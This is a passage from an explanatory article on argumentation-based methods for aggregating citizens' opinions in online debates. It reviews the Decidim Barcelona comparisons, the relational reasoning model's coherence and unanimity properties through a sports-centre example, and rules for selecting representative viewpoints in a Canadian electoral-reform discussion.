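The rules are fast enough for large debates. Once a program has counted the votes, the remaining computation grows in proportion to the total number of arguments and links. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues tested the balanced rule on artificial debates with 100 to 500 arguments and 1,000 to 100,000 participants, generating 100 debates for each combination of sizes. Any two arguments had a 50% chance of being linked, each link was equally likely to be an attack or a support, and the labels were random.

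Processing a debate with 500 arguments and 10,000 participants took a few seconds on a desktop computer, and with 100,000 participants it took a few tens of seconds. In a second test with 1,000 participants, denser graphs took longer, especially those with many arguments. Even the sparsest graphs in that test were far denser than real debates. In those with 500 arguments, an argument had about 60 others attacking or supporting it.

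For comparison, 12 consultations on Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where people debate draft laws, had an average of 655 arguments and 1,247 participants, but only about six arguments per article. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but random votes on random graphs can't show whether the verdicts are sensible.

### The Barcelona debates

Serramia and colleagues applied the balanced rule to real votes from 910 debates on Decidim Barcelona. It was the label-based method in their comparison, with likes treated as "in", dislikes as "out" and silence as "undecided". They also compared it with a simple average on a scale from 1 to 5. A like for an argument in favour of the proposal, or a dislike for one against it, counted as 5, and the opposite votes counted as 1. The proposal was accepted if the average was at least 4 and rejected if it was at most 2.

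The balanced rule gave the same verdict as the average on 814 proposals, or 89%. With wider, overlapping bands, in which an average of 3.8 could match either "in" or "undecided", the two agreed on 871, or 96%. Serramia and colleagues see this as a good sign, because averaging is a natural way to combine opinions. But it also means that accounting for the links rarely changed the verdict. The level of agreement is not evidence of which method is better when the two differ, and the researchers did not ask residents what they thought of the verdicts.

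The methods differed on proposal 408, for example. A comment that counted against it had four likes, and no other comment had more than one. The average was 2.33, on the negative side of neutral. The balanced rule accepted the proposal because it accepted one argument in favour and left two others undecided. This rule gives four likes no more weight than one. The methods agreed on proposal 50, which had a larger debate with 22 arguments. The balanced rule accepted nine arguments in favour, and the average was 4.15.

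Two methods can also agree because they share a mistake. In the Park Güell exchange, the balanced rule accepts the well-liked reply and rejects the unpopular argument for free entrance. It is undecided about the argument against free entrance, whose votes are tied. If nobody votes on the proposal itself, the rule rejects free entrance only because residents disliked an argument for it. The average also counts those dislikes as opposition to the proposal.

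The research group later combined its two methods and added a measure of resilience, meaning how well a verdict withstands new opposition. In *A digital platform for participatory citizen science*, Cerquides and López-Sánchez (2021) treat resilience as a sign of the quality of a debate. They test whether the decision changes when people add counter-arguments or opposing votes, and they present four such measures for proposal 50 and one other proposal. The neighbours' verdict would have little resilience, because one new objection with a single like would change the balanced result from acceptance to "undecided".

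Displaying resilience next to a verdict would warn a city against relying on a result that one more comment could overturn. But Decidim would first have to display a verdict. In *Aggregate the opinions issued in a debate*, an undated request to the platform's developers, López Sánchez notes that Decidim had not yet added any of the methods, although Barcelona's city council funded several of these research projects. The code is open source, but somebody would have to translate it into Ruby, Decidim's programming language.

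## What changes when participants can also dispute the links between statements?

If participants can dispute the links between statements, they no longer have to agree on what follows from what before they vote. In the target-oriented framework, a resident who thought an objection was true but irrelevant could vote for the objection but could not dispute its link to the proposal, so her vote would count against the proposal. The same research team later developed the relational reasoning model, in which participants rate both the statements and the links between them.

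In *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning*, Ganzer, Criado and colleagues (2023) want to remove two assumptions they treat as drawbacks of earlier models. The first is that participants agree on the structure of a debate, meaning which information is relevant and how it fits together. The second is that participants are rational, which earlier models build in by requiring consistent opinions.

Both criticisms fit the labelling models used for the detectives and the judges, but they fit other work less well. Methods for merging graphs already let people disagree about attacks, and both the social model of Leite and Martins and the team's own target-oriented framework accept any combination of votes. The criticism of rationality also finds support in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024), which considers strict consistency unrealistic online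 because people often don't know all the arguments when they vote.

In their introduction, Ganzer and colleagues go further and wrongly state that no existing model takes opinions on both statements and relationships. The 2013 model by Eğilmez and colleagues, which dealt with the comment about turtles, records votes for and against every argument and every attack. *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (2014) defines that model in the same terms. Eğilmez and colleagues also describe a 2012 method by Gabbay and Rodrigues in which each participant votes for the arguments and attacks she agrees with and against the rest. Ganzer and colleagues themselves acknowledge in their review of related work that the 2013 model includes opinions about relationships.

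The relational model keeps each person's ratings together, so a platform can tell whether the people who like an argument also accept its attack. The 2013 model pools the votes and loses this information. It also has only attacks, while the relational model doesn't distinguish between attack and support.

### Rating statements and links

In the relational model, a link is a piece of reasoning that leads from one or more statements to a consequence. "A sports centre will attract new businesses" links the proposal to the statement "new businesses". Every other statement must follow from the target, directly or through a chain of links, and links may not form a cycle. Each participant gives two kinds of rating:

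- A valuation, from −1 to 1, is how desirable she finds a statement.
- An acceptance degree, from 0 to 1, is how far she believes the reasoning behind a link.

Keeping the two apart lets a resident say that new businesses would be welcome but that a sports centre won't attract any.

Nobody has to decide in advance whether a consequence counts for or against the proposal. An owner may welcome higher property values while a tenant worries about them, and each can express this through her own valuation. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives this as a reason for avoiding fixed attacks, since some participants might classify the same relationship as a defence.

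This design suits plans better than questions of fact. The detectives in the murder case want to know whether the suspect was at the crime scene, and rating how desirable that statement is would not help them. Participants also can't argue about a link. A resident who doubts that the centre will attract businesses can give the link a low rating, but she can't attach her reason to it, because links lead only to statements.

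To compare a participant's opinion of a statement with her opinions of its consequences, the model calculates an estimate:

*e*(*s*) = (*w*₁ × *v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ × *v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are her valuations of the consequences of *s*, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are her acceptance degrees for the links that lead to them. The more she accepts a link, the more its consequence counts. If a statement has no consequences, or she gives all its links a 0, the estimate equals her direct valuation.

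Her opinion is ε-coherent if the difference between *v*(*s*) and *e*(*s*) is smaller than ε for every statement. Whoever runs the debate chooses ε between 0 and 1. The upper limit ensures that a person who values a statement at 1 can't be coherent if her estimate for it is zero or negative.

### The sports-centre debate

Ganzer and colleagues illustrate the model with a proposal to build a modern sports centre. Three people rate the proposal and five possible consequences. The 2020 version describes the participants in more detail. Participant 1 is a middle-aged woman whose family plays sports. Participant 2 is a retired man who has always lived in the neighbourhood and wants to preserve its character. Participant 3 is a postgraduate student who doesn't practise any sport that the centre would offer.

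| Statement | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports centre (target) | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Less historical character | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| More affluent residents | 0.7 | 1 | −0.8 |
| New businesses | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Less crime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher property values | −1 | 1 | −1 |

They also rate six links. Two lead from the centre to the loss of historical character, one as a general claim and the other on the grounds that a listed building would be demolished. The link to less crime starts from two statements together, on the reasoning that richer residents and more businesses will bring more security.

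| Link | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre → less historical character | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Centre → less historical character (demolition) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Centre → more affluent residents | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Centre → new businesses | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Affluent residents and businesses → less crime | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Less crime → higher property values | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

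For Participant 1, the estimate for the centre is (0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 1 × 1) / 1.8 = 0.59. Her direct valuation is 0.9, so the gap is about 0.3. The same calculation gives −0.26 for Participant 2 and −0.11 for Participant 3, so they are less opposed to the centre's consequences than to the centre itself.

Participant 1's opinion is nevertheless incoherent for every permitted ε. She values less crime at 1 but values its only posted consequence, higher property values, at −1. This gap of 2 is the largest possible, and Participant 3 has the same gap. Participant 2 likes higher property values, and his opinion is coherent for any ε above 0.5.

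### Three rules, three scores

The model offers three basic ways to combine these ratings. All of them average the participants' acceptance degrees for each link, but they score the statements differently:

- The direct rule averages the participants' valuations of each statement and ignores the links.
- The indirect rule averages the participants' estimates for each statement.
- The recursive rule starts from the statements without consequences and gives them their direct averages. It then works back to the target, scoring each statement by the weighted average of the collective scores of its consequences. The weights are the average acceptance degrees.

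| Statement | Direct | Indirect | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports centre (target) | −0.033 | 0.076 | −0.33 |
| Less historical character | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| More affluent residents | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| New businesses | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Less crime | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Higher property values | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Ganzer and colleagues suggest that a platform could accept a proposal automatically if its score reaches a threshold of zero or more. With a threshold of zero, the indirect rule accepts the sports centre and the other two rules reject it. The direct and indirect scores are both close to zero, so it isn't surprising that they fall on different sides of it. Participant 1 could have brought the direct score to exactly zero by reporting 1 instead of 0.9.

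The recursive score is harder to defend. All three participants give less crime the highest possible rating, yet the rule scores it at −0.33 because two of them dislike higher property values. It then passes that score back to the businesses and affluent residents that are supposed to reduce crime. The rule uses only the ratings of the two statements at the ends of the chains, which both happen to average −0.33, so participants' opinions of the sports centre, its businesses and its new residents have no effect.

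Any weighted average of −0.33 and −0.33 is −0.33, so the acceptance degrees don't affect the recursive result either. The three participants each rated six links, and all 18 ratings could have been different without changing the verdict.

The recursive score also depends heavily on where the chain stops. If nobody had mentioned property values, less crime would be an end statement with a score of 1, and the recursive score for the sports centre would be 0.42. The centre's direct and indirect scores would stay the same.

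Two families of rules mix these methods using a weight α between 0 and 1. The balanced family gives the direct score a weight of α and the indirect score a weight of 1 − α. The recursive family does the same with the direct and recursive scores. For the sports centre, the balanced score is positive if α is below about 0.70 and negative above that, while every rule in the recursive family rejects the proposal.

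### What the rules guarantee

Ganzer and colleagues compare the rules in four scenarios, depending on whether each participant is coherent and whether all participants give each link the same acceptance degree. Every rule treats participants equally and works for any combination of ratings. The other properties are more demanding:

- Collective coherence: the group's opinion is ε-coherent.
- Sided unanimity: a statement that everybody values above zero gets a positive score, and one that everybody values below zero gets a negative score.
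- Weak unanimity: the same, but only if everybody gives the statement 1 or everybody gives it −1.
- Endorsed unanimity: a statement gets a positive score if everybody gives all its immediate consequences 1, and a negative score if everybody gives them −1.
- Familiar monotonicity: a statement's score never falls when people value it more highly, provided their ratings of its links and immediate consequences stay the same.

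If participants can be incoherent, the results are as follows.

| Property | Direct | Indirect | Recursive | Balanced family | Recursive family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective coherence | no | no | yes | no | if α < ε/2 |
| Sided unanimity | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weak unanimity | yes | no | no | if α > 1/2 | if α > 1/2 |
| Endorsed unanimity | no | yes | no | if α < 1/2 | no |
| Familiar monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

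These results hold whether or not participants agree on the links. Every failure in the table can occur with a single participant whose opinions contradict each other, and with only one participant there can be no disagreement about the links.

Several of these failures occur in the sports-centre debate. Under the recursive rule, the negative score for less crime violates weak unanimity. The negative score for new businesses violates endorsed unanimity, because everybody gives 1 to the only consequence of new businesses. The indirect rule gives new businesses a score of 1 and less crime a score of −0.33, so its result is not coherent.

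The recursive rule's failure of familiar monotonicity seems less serious. The property holds only a statement's immediate consequences fixed, so people can still change their minds about statements further down the chain. A rule that takes the whole chain into account can reasonably give a different result when they do.

The coherence threshold for the recursive family follows from the pure recursive rule, which leaves no gap between a statement's score and the estimate from its consequences. Any gap in the mixed result therefore comes from the direct part, which can contribute at most 2α, so α must be below ε/2 to guarantee coherence. The threshold for weak unanimity follows from the case where everybody values a proposal at 1 but the recursive rule gives it −1. The mixed score is then α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1, which is positive only if α is above 1/2.

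Since ε is below 1, ε/2 is below 1/2, so no member of the family can guarantee both properties. For example, if ε is 0.4, a city might set α to 0.1 to guarantee a coherent result, but a proposal that everybody rates 1 could then score −0.8.

The thresholds describe the worst case, so a particular debate may have a coherent result without meeting them. With ε at 0.5 and α at 0.3, the sports-centre debate has a coherent result in which the statement about less crime scores 0.07. However, a city would have to choose α before seeing the ratings, because otherwise it could pick the value that gives the verdict it wants.

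### When participants are coherent

Some of the failures disappear if every participant is coherent. The table separates the two scenarios only for collective coherence, because the other properties don't depend on whether participants agree about the links.

| Property | Direct | Indirect | Recursive | Balanced family | Recursive family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective coherence, links disputed | no | no | yes | no | if α < ε/2 |
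| Collective coherence, links agreed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sided unanimity | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weak unanimity | yes | yes | no | yes | if α > 1/2 |
| Endorsed unanimity | yes | yes | no | yes | if α > 1/(2 − ε) |
| Familiar monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Coherence brings a person's direct valuation of a statement close to her estimate, so unanimity about the statement constrains the indirect rule's result, and unanimity about its consequences constrains the direct rule's result. Coherence helps the recursive rule less, because small gaps can add up along a chain. Suppose a participant values six successive statements in a chain at 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. Neighbouring values differ by only 0.4, so she is coherent for an ε of 0.5. The recursive rule still gives −1 to the first statement, which she values at 1.

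Disputed links can make a group incoherent even when every member is perfectly coherent. Suppose two residents both value the sports centre at −1. One is sure that it will bring new businesses, which she values at −1. The other values new businesses at 1 but is sure that the centre won't bring any. On average, they value new businesses at 0 and accept the link at 0.5. The group's estimate for the centre is therefore 0, although both residents value it at −1.

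This is the numerical version of agreement for different reasons, which also caused trouble for the methods that merge graphs. Only the averages are incoherent. The two residents understand their own positions, and a city could easily interpret their votes on the proposal.

Agreement about the links would prevent such cases. Ganzer Ripoll considers such agreement quite a reasonable assumption, which is odd for a model designed to allow disagreement about links. The thesis suggests a debate in two stages. The group would first settle on one acceptance degree for each link, and participants would then rate the statements. This would be easy to adopt because most platforms already fix the links.

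But imposing agreement can remove the coherence that the guarantee also requires. If the two residents settle on 0.5 for the link to new businesses, the man who denied the link now has an estimate of 1 for a centre he values at −1, which makes him incoherent even though he hasn't changed his mind about anything. The group's gap is still 1.

When participants are coherent and agree on the links, the direct rule has every property in the table, and Ganzer and colleagues recommend it. The rule ignores both links and acceptance degrees when it scores a statement, so in this best case a city could get the recommended verdict by asking participants only to rate the proposal and averaging their ratings.

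### How much is coherence worth?

For real debates, where participants may be incoherent, Ganzer and colleagues prefer the recursive family. As with the balanced rule, they put collective coherence ahead of unanimity, this time because they see coherence as the foundation for accepting collective decisions. They think the decision-maker should choose α according to the debate and the properties to be guaranteed.

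A much simpler way to obtain a coherent result is to divide each statement's direct average by ten. All scores then lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so no gap exceeds 0.2, and the result is coherent for any ε above 0.2. A smaller ε requires a larger divisor. Every score keeps its sign, so sided and weak unanimity still hold, and familiar monotonicity does too.

Coherence and unanimity are therefore compatible in general, even though no member of the recursive family can guarantee both. Ganzer and colleagues leave the question of which properties conflict to future work. Dividing by ten makes the scores coherent without reconciling the residents' opinions about crime and property values, because the definition requires only that numbers be close. A positive score next to a negative one also counts as coherent if both are small enough.

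A better requirement might compare the signs or account for the spread of the scores. Even then, a city would need a reason to prefer a coherent verdict to one that follows people's direct opinions. The sports-centre debate gives little reason to, since only one of the three basic rules produces a coherent result, and in that result the group objects to a reduction in crime.

### Problems with averaging

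The estimate is an average, so an extra benefit can reduce support for a proposal. Suppose the only consequence of a park is cleaner air, which a resident values at 1, so her estimate for the park is also 1. If somebody points out that the park would also provide a pleasant shortcut, which she values at 0.2 and finds equally plausible, her estimate falls to 0.6.

A consequence that Participant 1 doesn't care about has the same effect. She is neutral about the neighbourhood's historical character, but the two links to it still make up 0.7 of her total weight of 1.8. Without them, her estimate for the sports centre would be 0.97 instead of 0.59.

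Averaging also limits the effect of disputing a link. If a statement has only one link, that link's acceptance degree cancels out. Suppose the centre's only link were to the loss of historical character. A resident who valued that loss at −1 would have an estimate of −1 for the centre whether she was certain of the link or gave it a plausibility of 0.01. If she lowered that plausibility to 0, her estimate would jump from −1 to the value she gave the centre itself.

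This also happens in the sports-centre debate. Participant 3 accepts the link to less crime at only 0.3, but the estimates for affluent residents and new businesses use the full value of less crime because neither has any other consequence. The calculation also credits each of them with the whole reduction in crime, although the link requires both together.

Multiplying each valuation by its acceptance degree and adding up the results would avoid most of these problems. A doubtful harm would then count for less than a certain one, and an extra benefit could never lower the estimate. Ganzer and colleagues allow other formulas for the estimate, as long as a higher valuation never lowers it. But a sum would need rescaling to stay between −1 and 1, and the proof of coherence for the recursive family relies on the average.

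Silence is as much of a problem here as when merging graphs, because an acceptance degree of 0 means full disagreement and there is no rating for "I haven't considered this". Participants can be inconsistent, but each must give a complete opinion, which takes 12 numbers in this small debate.

### Missing reasons

Like Cathy in the debate about clearing leaves, Participant 1 may look incoherent only because the graph lacks her reason. She probably wants less crime because she wants to be safe, but nobody has posted safety as a consequence.

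The omission at the top of the graph is stranger, because none of the five consequences is about sport, although all three participants give reasons that involve it. In the 2020 version, Participant 1 likes the proposal because her family plays sports, Participant 2 has no interest in sports and would prefer another kind of public building, and Participant 3 doesn't practise the sports on offer. The direct rule takes these reasons into account through the ratings of the proposal, while the indirect and recursive rules leave them out.

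Adding a single obvious reason can reverse the result. Suppose somebody posts "residents are safer" as a consequence of less crime, and all three participants value it at 1 and fully accept the link. The recursive score for less crime rises from −0.33 to 0.39, and the score for the sports centre rises from −0.33 to 0.08. Participants 1 and 3 remain incoherent because their ratings of safety and property values average zero, which is 1 below their rating of less crime.

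Ganzer Ripoll uses this weakness as a diagnostic. If the share of participants who are incoherent about a statement exceeds a chosen threshold, the statement has "systematic incoherence", and somebody should check the graph around it. With a threshold of one half, the method would flag the statement "less crime", because two of the three participants are incoherent about it. This seems a better use of coherence than requiring the verdict to be coherent, because the people running the debate can ask what is missing before they calculate a result.

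Redundant information is the other likely cause, according to the thesis. The sports-centre graph may contain an example. In the 2020 version, the demolition of historic buildings was the reasoning behind the first link to historical character, and the later version also gives the demolition a separate link. Removing the separate link would raise the indirect score for the centre from 0.08 to 0.25. Participant 2's estimate would change from −0.26 to 0.04, even though he would still have all the same reasons for opposing the centre.

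A high rate of incoherence is not enough to determine whether a reason is missing, a reason is redundant, or participants are really confused. Somebody has to read the comments or ask the participants to find out.

### No cycles

The ban on cycles is a limitation, but Ganzer and colleagues defend it. They argue that circular reasoning is generally fallacious because its premises need proof as much as its conclusion does, and that the ban therefore excludes only faulty debates. They add that the main participatory platforms, including Decidim, don't allow cycles anyway.

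This is a good defence if links are steps in a proof. But the links in the example are predictions about a neighbourhood, where one change can reinforce another. Affluent residents and new businesses reduce crime, less crime raises property values, and higher property values may attract more affluent residents. This loop is not fallacious, and a resident worried about rising rents might well want to post it, but the model would have to exclude the last link.

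Only the recursive rule needs the ban on cycles. It has to start from statements that have no consequences, and a graph with cycles may not have any. The direct rule doesn't use links, and the indirect rule uses only links one step ahead, so both would still work without the ban.

Ganzer Ripoll later removed the ban in a more abstract model that can represent several others, including Dung's frameworks. It assigns 1, 0 and −1 to the labels "in", "undecided" and "out", gives every attack a value of −1, and replaces the weighted average with a minimum. For any argument that has attackers, coherence then requires exactly the label that a complete labelling would. This model can express the mutual attacks between the alibi and the crime-scene evidence, which the sports-centre version can't. The thesis uses it to look for faults in debates and doesn't provide a rule for reaching a verdict.

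## What if a debate supports several defensible positions?

When a debate supports several defensible positions, a group can report a few of them instead of combining everybody's opinions into one verdict. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, give the example of a medical decision under time pressure. The debate has seven arguments and three defensible positions:

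- Start treatment X, because it has strong short-term benefits and the effectiveness of treatment Y needs more testing.
- Start treatment Y, because it has fewer side effects and somebody must first evaluate the long-term risks of X.
- Wait for more data, because X's risks need evaluation and Y's effectiveness needs more testing.

Each decision is acceptable in one of these positions, so a list of acceptable arguments would not show how far apart the positions are. Fichte and colleagues measure the distance between two positions by counting the arguments that appear in exactly one of them. The positions for X and Y share no arguments and are six apart. The position for waiting shares one reason with each and is four away from both. Large distances indicate deep disagreement, and considering only one position can easily hide trade-offs.

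These distances depend only on the graph. To find out which positions people hold, a platform also needs votes. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) use both in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*. Their method chooses a small number of preferred extensions, which they call viewpoints, that together represent the voters as well as possible. They object to the opinion groups on Polis partly because the comments chosen to represent a group may contradict one another. The same can happen with the methods in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which select comments without an argument graph.

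### Electoral reform in Canada

The model, called an approval-based social argumentation framework, consists of an argumentation framework and one approval ballot for each voter. A ballot is the set of arguments the voter approves of. It must contain at least one argument, but it can be incomplete or contradictory.

Bernreiter and colleagues illustrate this with real votes from an online discussion about replacing Canada's first-past-the-post system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. They selected eight comments, some about proportional representation in general and others comparing two versions of it. The two versions are the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates, and a mixed-member system, which combines district seats with party seats. The 187 ballots give the following totals.

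| Label | Argument | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Proportional systems divide opinion so much that nothing gets done | 11 |
| F2 | First-past-the-post makes government more stable | 40 |
| P1 | A party's share of seats should match its share of the vote | 111 |
| P2 | Proportional representation makes parties cooperate | 88 |
| P3 | Proportional representation prevents wild swings in policy | 89 |
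| S1 | The single transferable vote doesn't build parties into the system | 9 |
| S2 | It is simple to name a favourite candidate and some alternatives | 8 |
| M1 | A mixed-member system is simpler, so the public is likelier to support it | 6 |

The researchers drew the attacks by hand. F1 attacks P1 and P2, but only P2 attacks F1 back, so P1 needs P2 to defend it. F2 and P3 attack each other, and M1 conflicts with both S1 and S2. Each preferred extension therefore contains either F1 or the pair P1 and P2, either F2 or P3, and either M1 or the pair S1 and S2. These three separate choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 preferred extensions.

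Real ballots look very different from these positions. Almost half the voters (87) approved only one of the eight arguments. The most common ballot, cast by 33 voters, contains only P1, which can't defend itself. Another 21 voters approved arguments that conflict, including seven who approved F2 and all three arguments for proportional representation. The method Rossie and colleagues proposed in the same year assumes nobody approves two conflicting arguments, so these 21 ballots would be invalid.

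### Scoring a viewpoint

A viewpoint's representation score for a voter is the share of her approved arguments that it contains. If the outcome has several viewpoints, only her highest score counts. Bernreiter and colleagues assume that a voter who thought about all the arguments for long enough would reach one consistent position, and they treat her ballot as incomplete evidence of that position.

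Three of the eight viewpoints matter most here:

- Reform: P1, P2, P3, S1 and S2.
- Compromise: F2, P1, P2 and M1.
- Status quo: F1, F2 and M1.

Suppose a council wants to see two viewpoints, and a voter approves arguments F2 and P1. The compromise viewpoint contains both, so the pair of reform and compromise gets a score of 2/2 = 1 for her. Reform and status quo each contain only one, so that pair gets 1/2.

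| Ballot | Voters | Reform and compromise | Reform and status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| F2, P1 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F2, P1, P2, P3 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all ballots | 187 | 0.938 | 0.936 |

The averages are almost equal, but the pairs benefit different voters. Replacing compromise with status quo gives the three voters who approve only F1 a viewpoint that contains their argument, but the nine voters who approve F2 and P1 no longer have a single viewpoint that contains both.

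### Why perfect representation can be impossible

A voter is perfectly represented if her score is 1. No outcome can perfectly represent the 21 voters whose ballots contain conflicting arguments, because a preferred extension never contains two arguments that conflict.

A voter can score below 1 even if her ballot is consistent. In one of the paper's examples, a voter approves four arguments, two of which no position can defend. Her best viewpoint contains the other two, so her score can't exceed 2/4. This problem disappears if every attack is mutual, because each argument then attacks its own attackers. With enough viewpoints, every voter with a consistent ballot can then have a score of 1.

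Bernreiter and colleagues also define core-representation, which divides by the largest number of the voter's arguments that any viewpoint contains. The voter with two indefensible arguments then scores 2/2 = 1. The seven voters who approved F2, P1, P2 and P3 also score 1, because no viewpoint contains more than three of these arguments. One viewpoint per voter is always enough to give everybody a core score of 1. The Canadian debate needs only three viewpoints (reform, compromise and status quo) to do this for all 187 voters. A council willing to read three viewpoints would not have to choose between the two pairs.

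Core scores can hide unrepresented voters, however. If no viewpoint contains any of a voter's arguments, she gets a score of 1 by definition. Suppose a thousand residents approve only one complaint, and somebody posts a reply that nobody answers. Every viewpoint then leaves out the complaint, but all thousand residents count as perfectly represented.

Deciding whether *k* viewpoints can give everybody an ordinary score of 1 is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. To check an answer, a program confirms that each proposed set of arguments is free of conflict and defends itself, and that every ballot fits inside one of the sets. The sets don't need to be as large as possible, because any set that passes can be extended to a preferred extension.

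Finding an answer is hard even with one voter who approves one argument, because deciding whether any preferred extension contains that argument is NP-complete. A standard construction, which Fichte and colleagues also use, shows why. It starts with any puzzle that has yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each choice becomes a "yes" argument and a "no" argument that attack each other. Each condition becomes an objection to the approved argument, and every choice that satisfies the condition attacks that objection. A defensible position can include the approved argument exactly when some combination of choices satisfies all the conditions. A quick method for finding viewpoints would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

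The corresponding question for core scores is harder still, even with two voters, because a program must first work out the best each voter could get.

### Four ways to choose

If perfect representation is impossible or would take too many viewpoints, a council can fix the number of viewpoints and look for the best set of that size. Bernreiter and colleagues propose four rules:

- Utilitarian maximises the average score.
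- Egalitarian maximises the lowest score.
- Harmonic sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total. Poorly represented voters therefore count more.
- MaxCov maximises the number of voters with a score of 1.

Their example with four voters and room for one viewpoint separates the rules.

| Viewpoint | Voters' scores | Sum | Lowest | Harmonic total | Perfect scores |
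|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0 |

Utilitarian and MaxCov select the first viewpoint, Harmonic the second and Egalitarian the third. In the Canadian debate, Utilitarian and MaxCov select reform and compromise, while Harmonic and Egalitarian select reform and status quo.

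The second pair seems the better summary of a divided public. Its viewpoints share no argument, so Fichte and colleagues' measure puts them eight apart, the maximum for this debate. The reform and compromise viewpoints are only five apart, and both contain P1 and P2. A council that saw only those two might conclude that everyone wants seats to match votes, although 18 voters approved only arguments for first-past-the-post. Distance alone cannot select the better pair, since four pairs are eight apart.

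### What large groups can expect

Justified representation, a fairness requirement from committee elections, protects large groups of voters who agree. For an outcome of *k* viewpoints, a group qualifies if it contains at least 1/*k* of the voters and some viewpoint would give all of them a score of 1. The strong version requires the outcome to include such a viewpoint for every qualifying group.

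No rule can always satisfy the strong version. Suppose four residents agree that a vacant lot should not stay empty. The first approves only that argument, while the second also approves a playground, the third a market and the fourth a garden. The three uses conflict, so there are three viewpoints. If the outcome has room for two viewpoints, any two residents who fit one viewpoint qualify for a place. The first resident forms such a group with each of the others, so three groups have claims to two places.

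The ordinary version requires only that at least one member of each qualifying group has a score of 1. MaxCov always satisfies it. If MaxCov left out a whole group, its *k* viewpoints would perfectly represent at most the remaining voters, so at least one viewpoint would add fewer than 1/*k* of the electorate to those with perfect scores. Replacing that viewpoint with the group's own would increase the number of perfect scores, which is impossible because MaxCov already maximises it.

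The other three rules can fail to provide justified representation. In the paper's counterexample, two of four voters submit the same ballot of four arguments, and the outcome has room for two viewpoints. Including the viewpoint that matches their ballot gives the four voters scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1/4. Leaving it out allows scores of 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, which are better under all three rules, so half the electorate agrees completely but doesn't get its own viewpoint. The injustice is fairly mild, since these voters still see three of their four arguments, but under justified representation, a score of 3/4 counts no more than 0.

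The requirement also does not protect small minorities. With two viewpoints, a group in the Canadian debate needs at least 94 members to qualify, so MaxCov can satisfy the requirement while giving the three voters who approve only F1 a score of 0.

### Speed and simulations

All four rules are NP-hard to compute. A program can list the preferred extensions and compare every possible selection, but there may be too many selections to check. For example, thirty arguments in ten groups of three rivals have 59,049 preferred extensions, and there are about 34 trillion ways to choose three of them.

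Each rule has a greedy version, which chooses the best single viewpoint and then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the result until it has enough. This avoids comparing whole selections. Bernreiter and colleagues compared the exact and greedy versions of Utilitarian on artificial debates with roughly 100 voters, allowing 45 seconds for each.

| Preferred extensions | Exact: solved | Exact: average seconds | Greedy: solved | Greedy: average seconds |
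|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 30 of 30 | 0.03 | 30 of 30 | 0.01 |
| 18–22 | 30 of 30 | 5.63 | 30 of 30 | 0.03 |
| 23–27 | 1 of 30 | 17.24 | 30 of 30 | 0.06 |
| 28–32 | 0 of 30 | – | 30 of 30 | 0.12 |

The greedy version took 22 seconds to choose 64 viewpoints from 256, and ran out of time choosing 128 from 512. It loses little quality for most rules. When it chose three viewpoints, its average result was always at least 99% of the best possible for Utilitarian, 98% for MaxCov and 96% for Harmonic. For Egalitarian, the average fell as low as 89%, and as low as 74% when it chose five.

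The researchers generated 2,750 debates to compare the rules themselves. Each debate had ten preferred extensions, and twenty voters leaned towards each of five of them. A noise setting determined how often voters approved arguments outside the extension they leaned towards.

Three or four viewpoints represented these voters nearly as well as five, and adding a sixth or seventh helped little. Every rule did better than choosing viewpoints at random, although random choices also scored fairly high on average. Harmonic almost matched Egalitarian on the score of the worst-represented voter, while MaxCov did poorly. Utilitarian and MaxCov recovered the original positions best, with Harmonic close behind. Utilitarian also gave almost as many voters a perfect score as MaxCov did.

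The researchers recommend MaxCov when justified representation is important, and otherwise Utilitarian for efficiency or Harmonic for fairness. Harmonic has the stronger case for a council that wants to understand its public, because in the Canadian debate it revealed the opposing camp and lowered the average score by only 0.002.

### Finding one correct position

A representative selection of positions is less useful when a debate has a correct answer. *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial in which suspect X is guilty, suspect Y is guilty, or the evidence establishes neither. The jury needs to find the right position, however many jurors hold the others.

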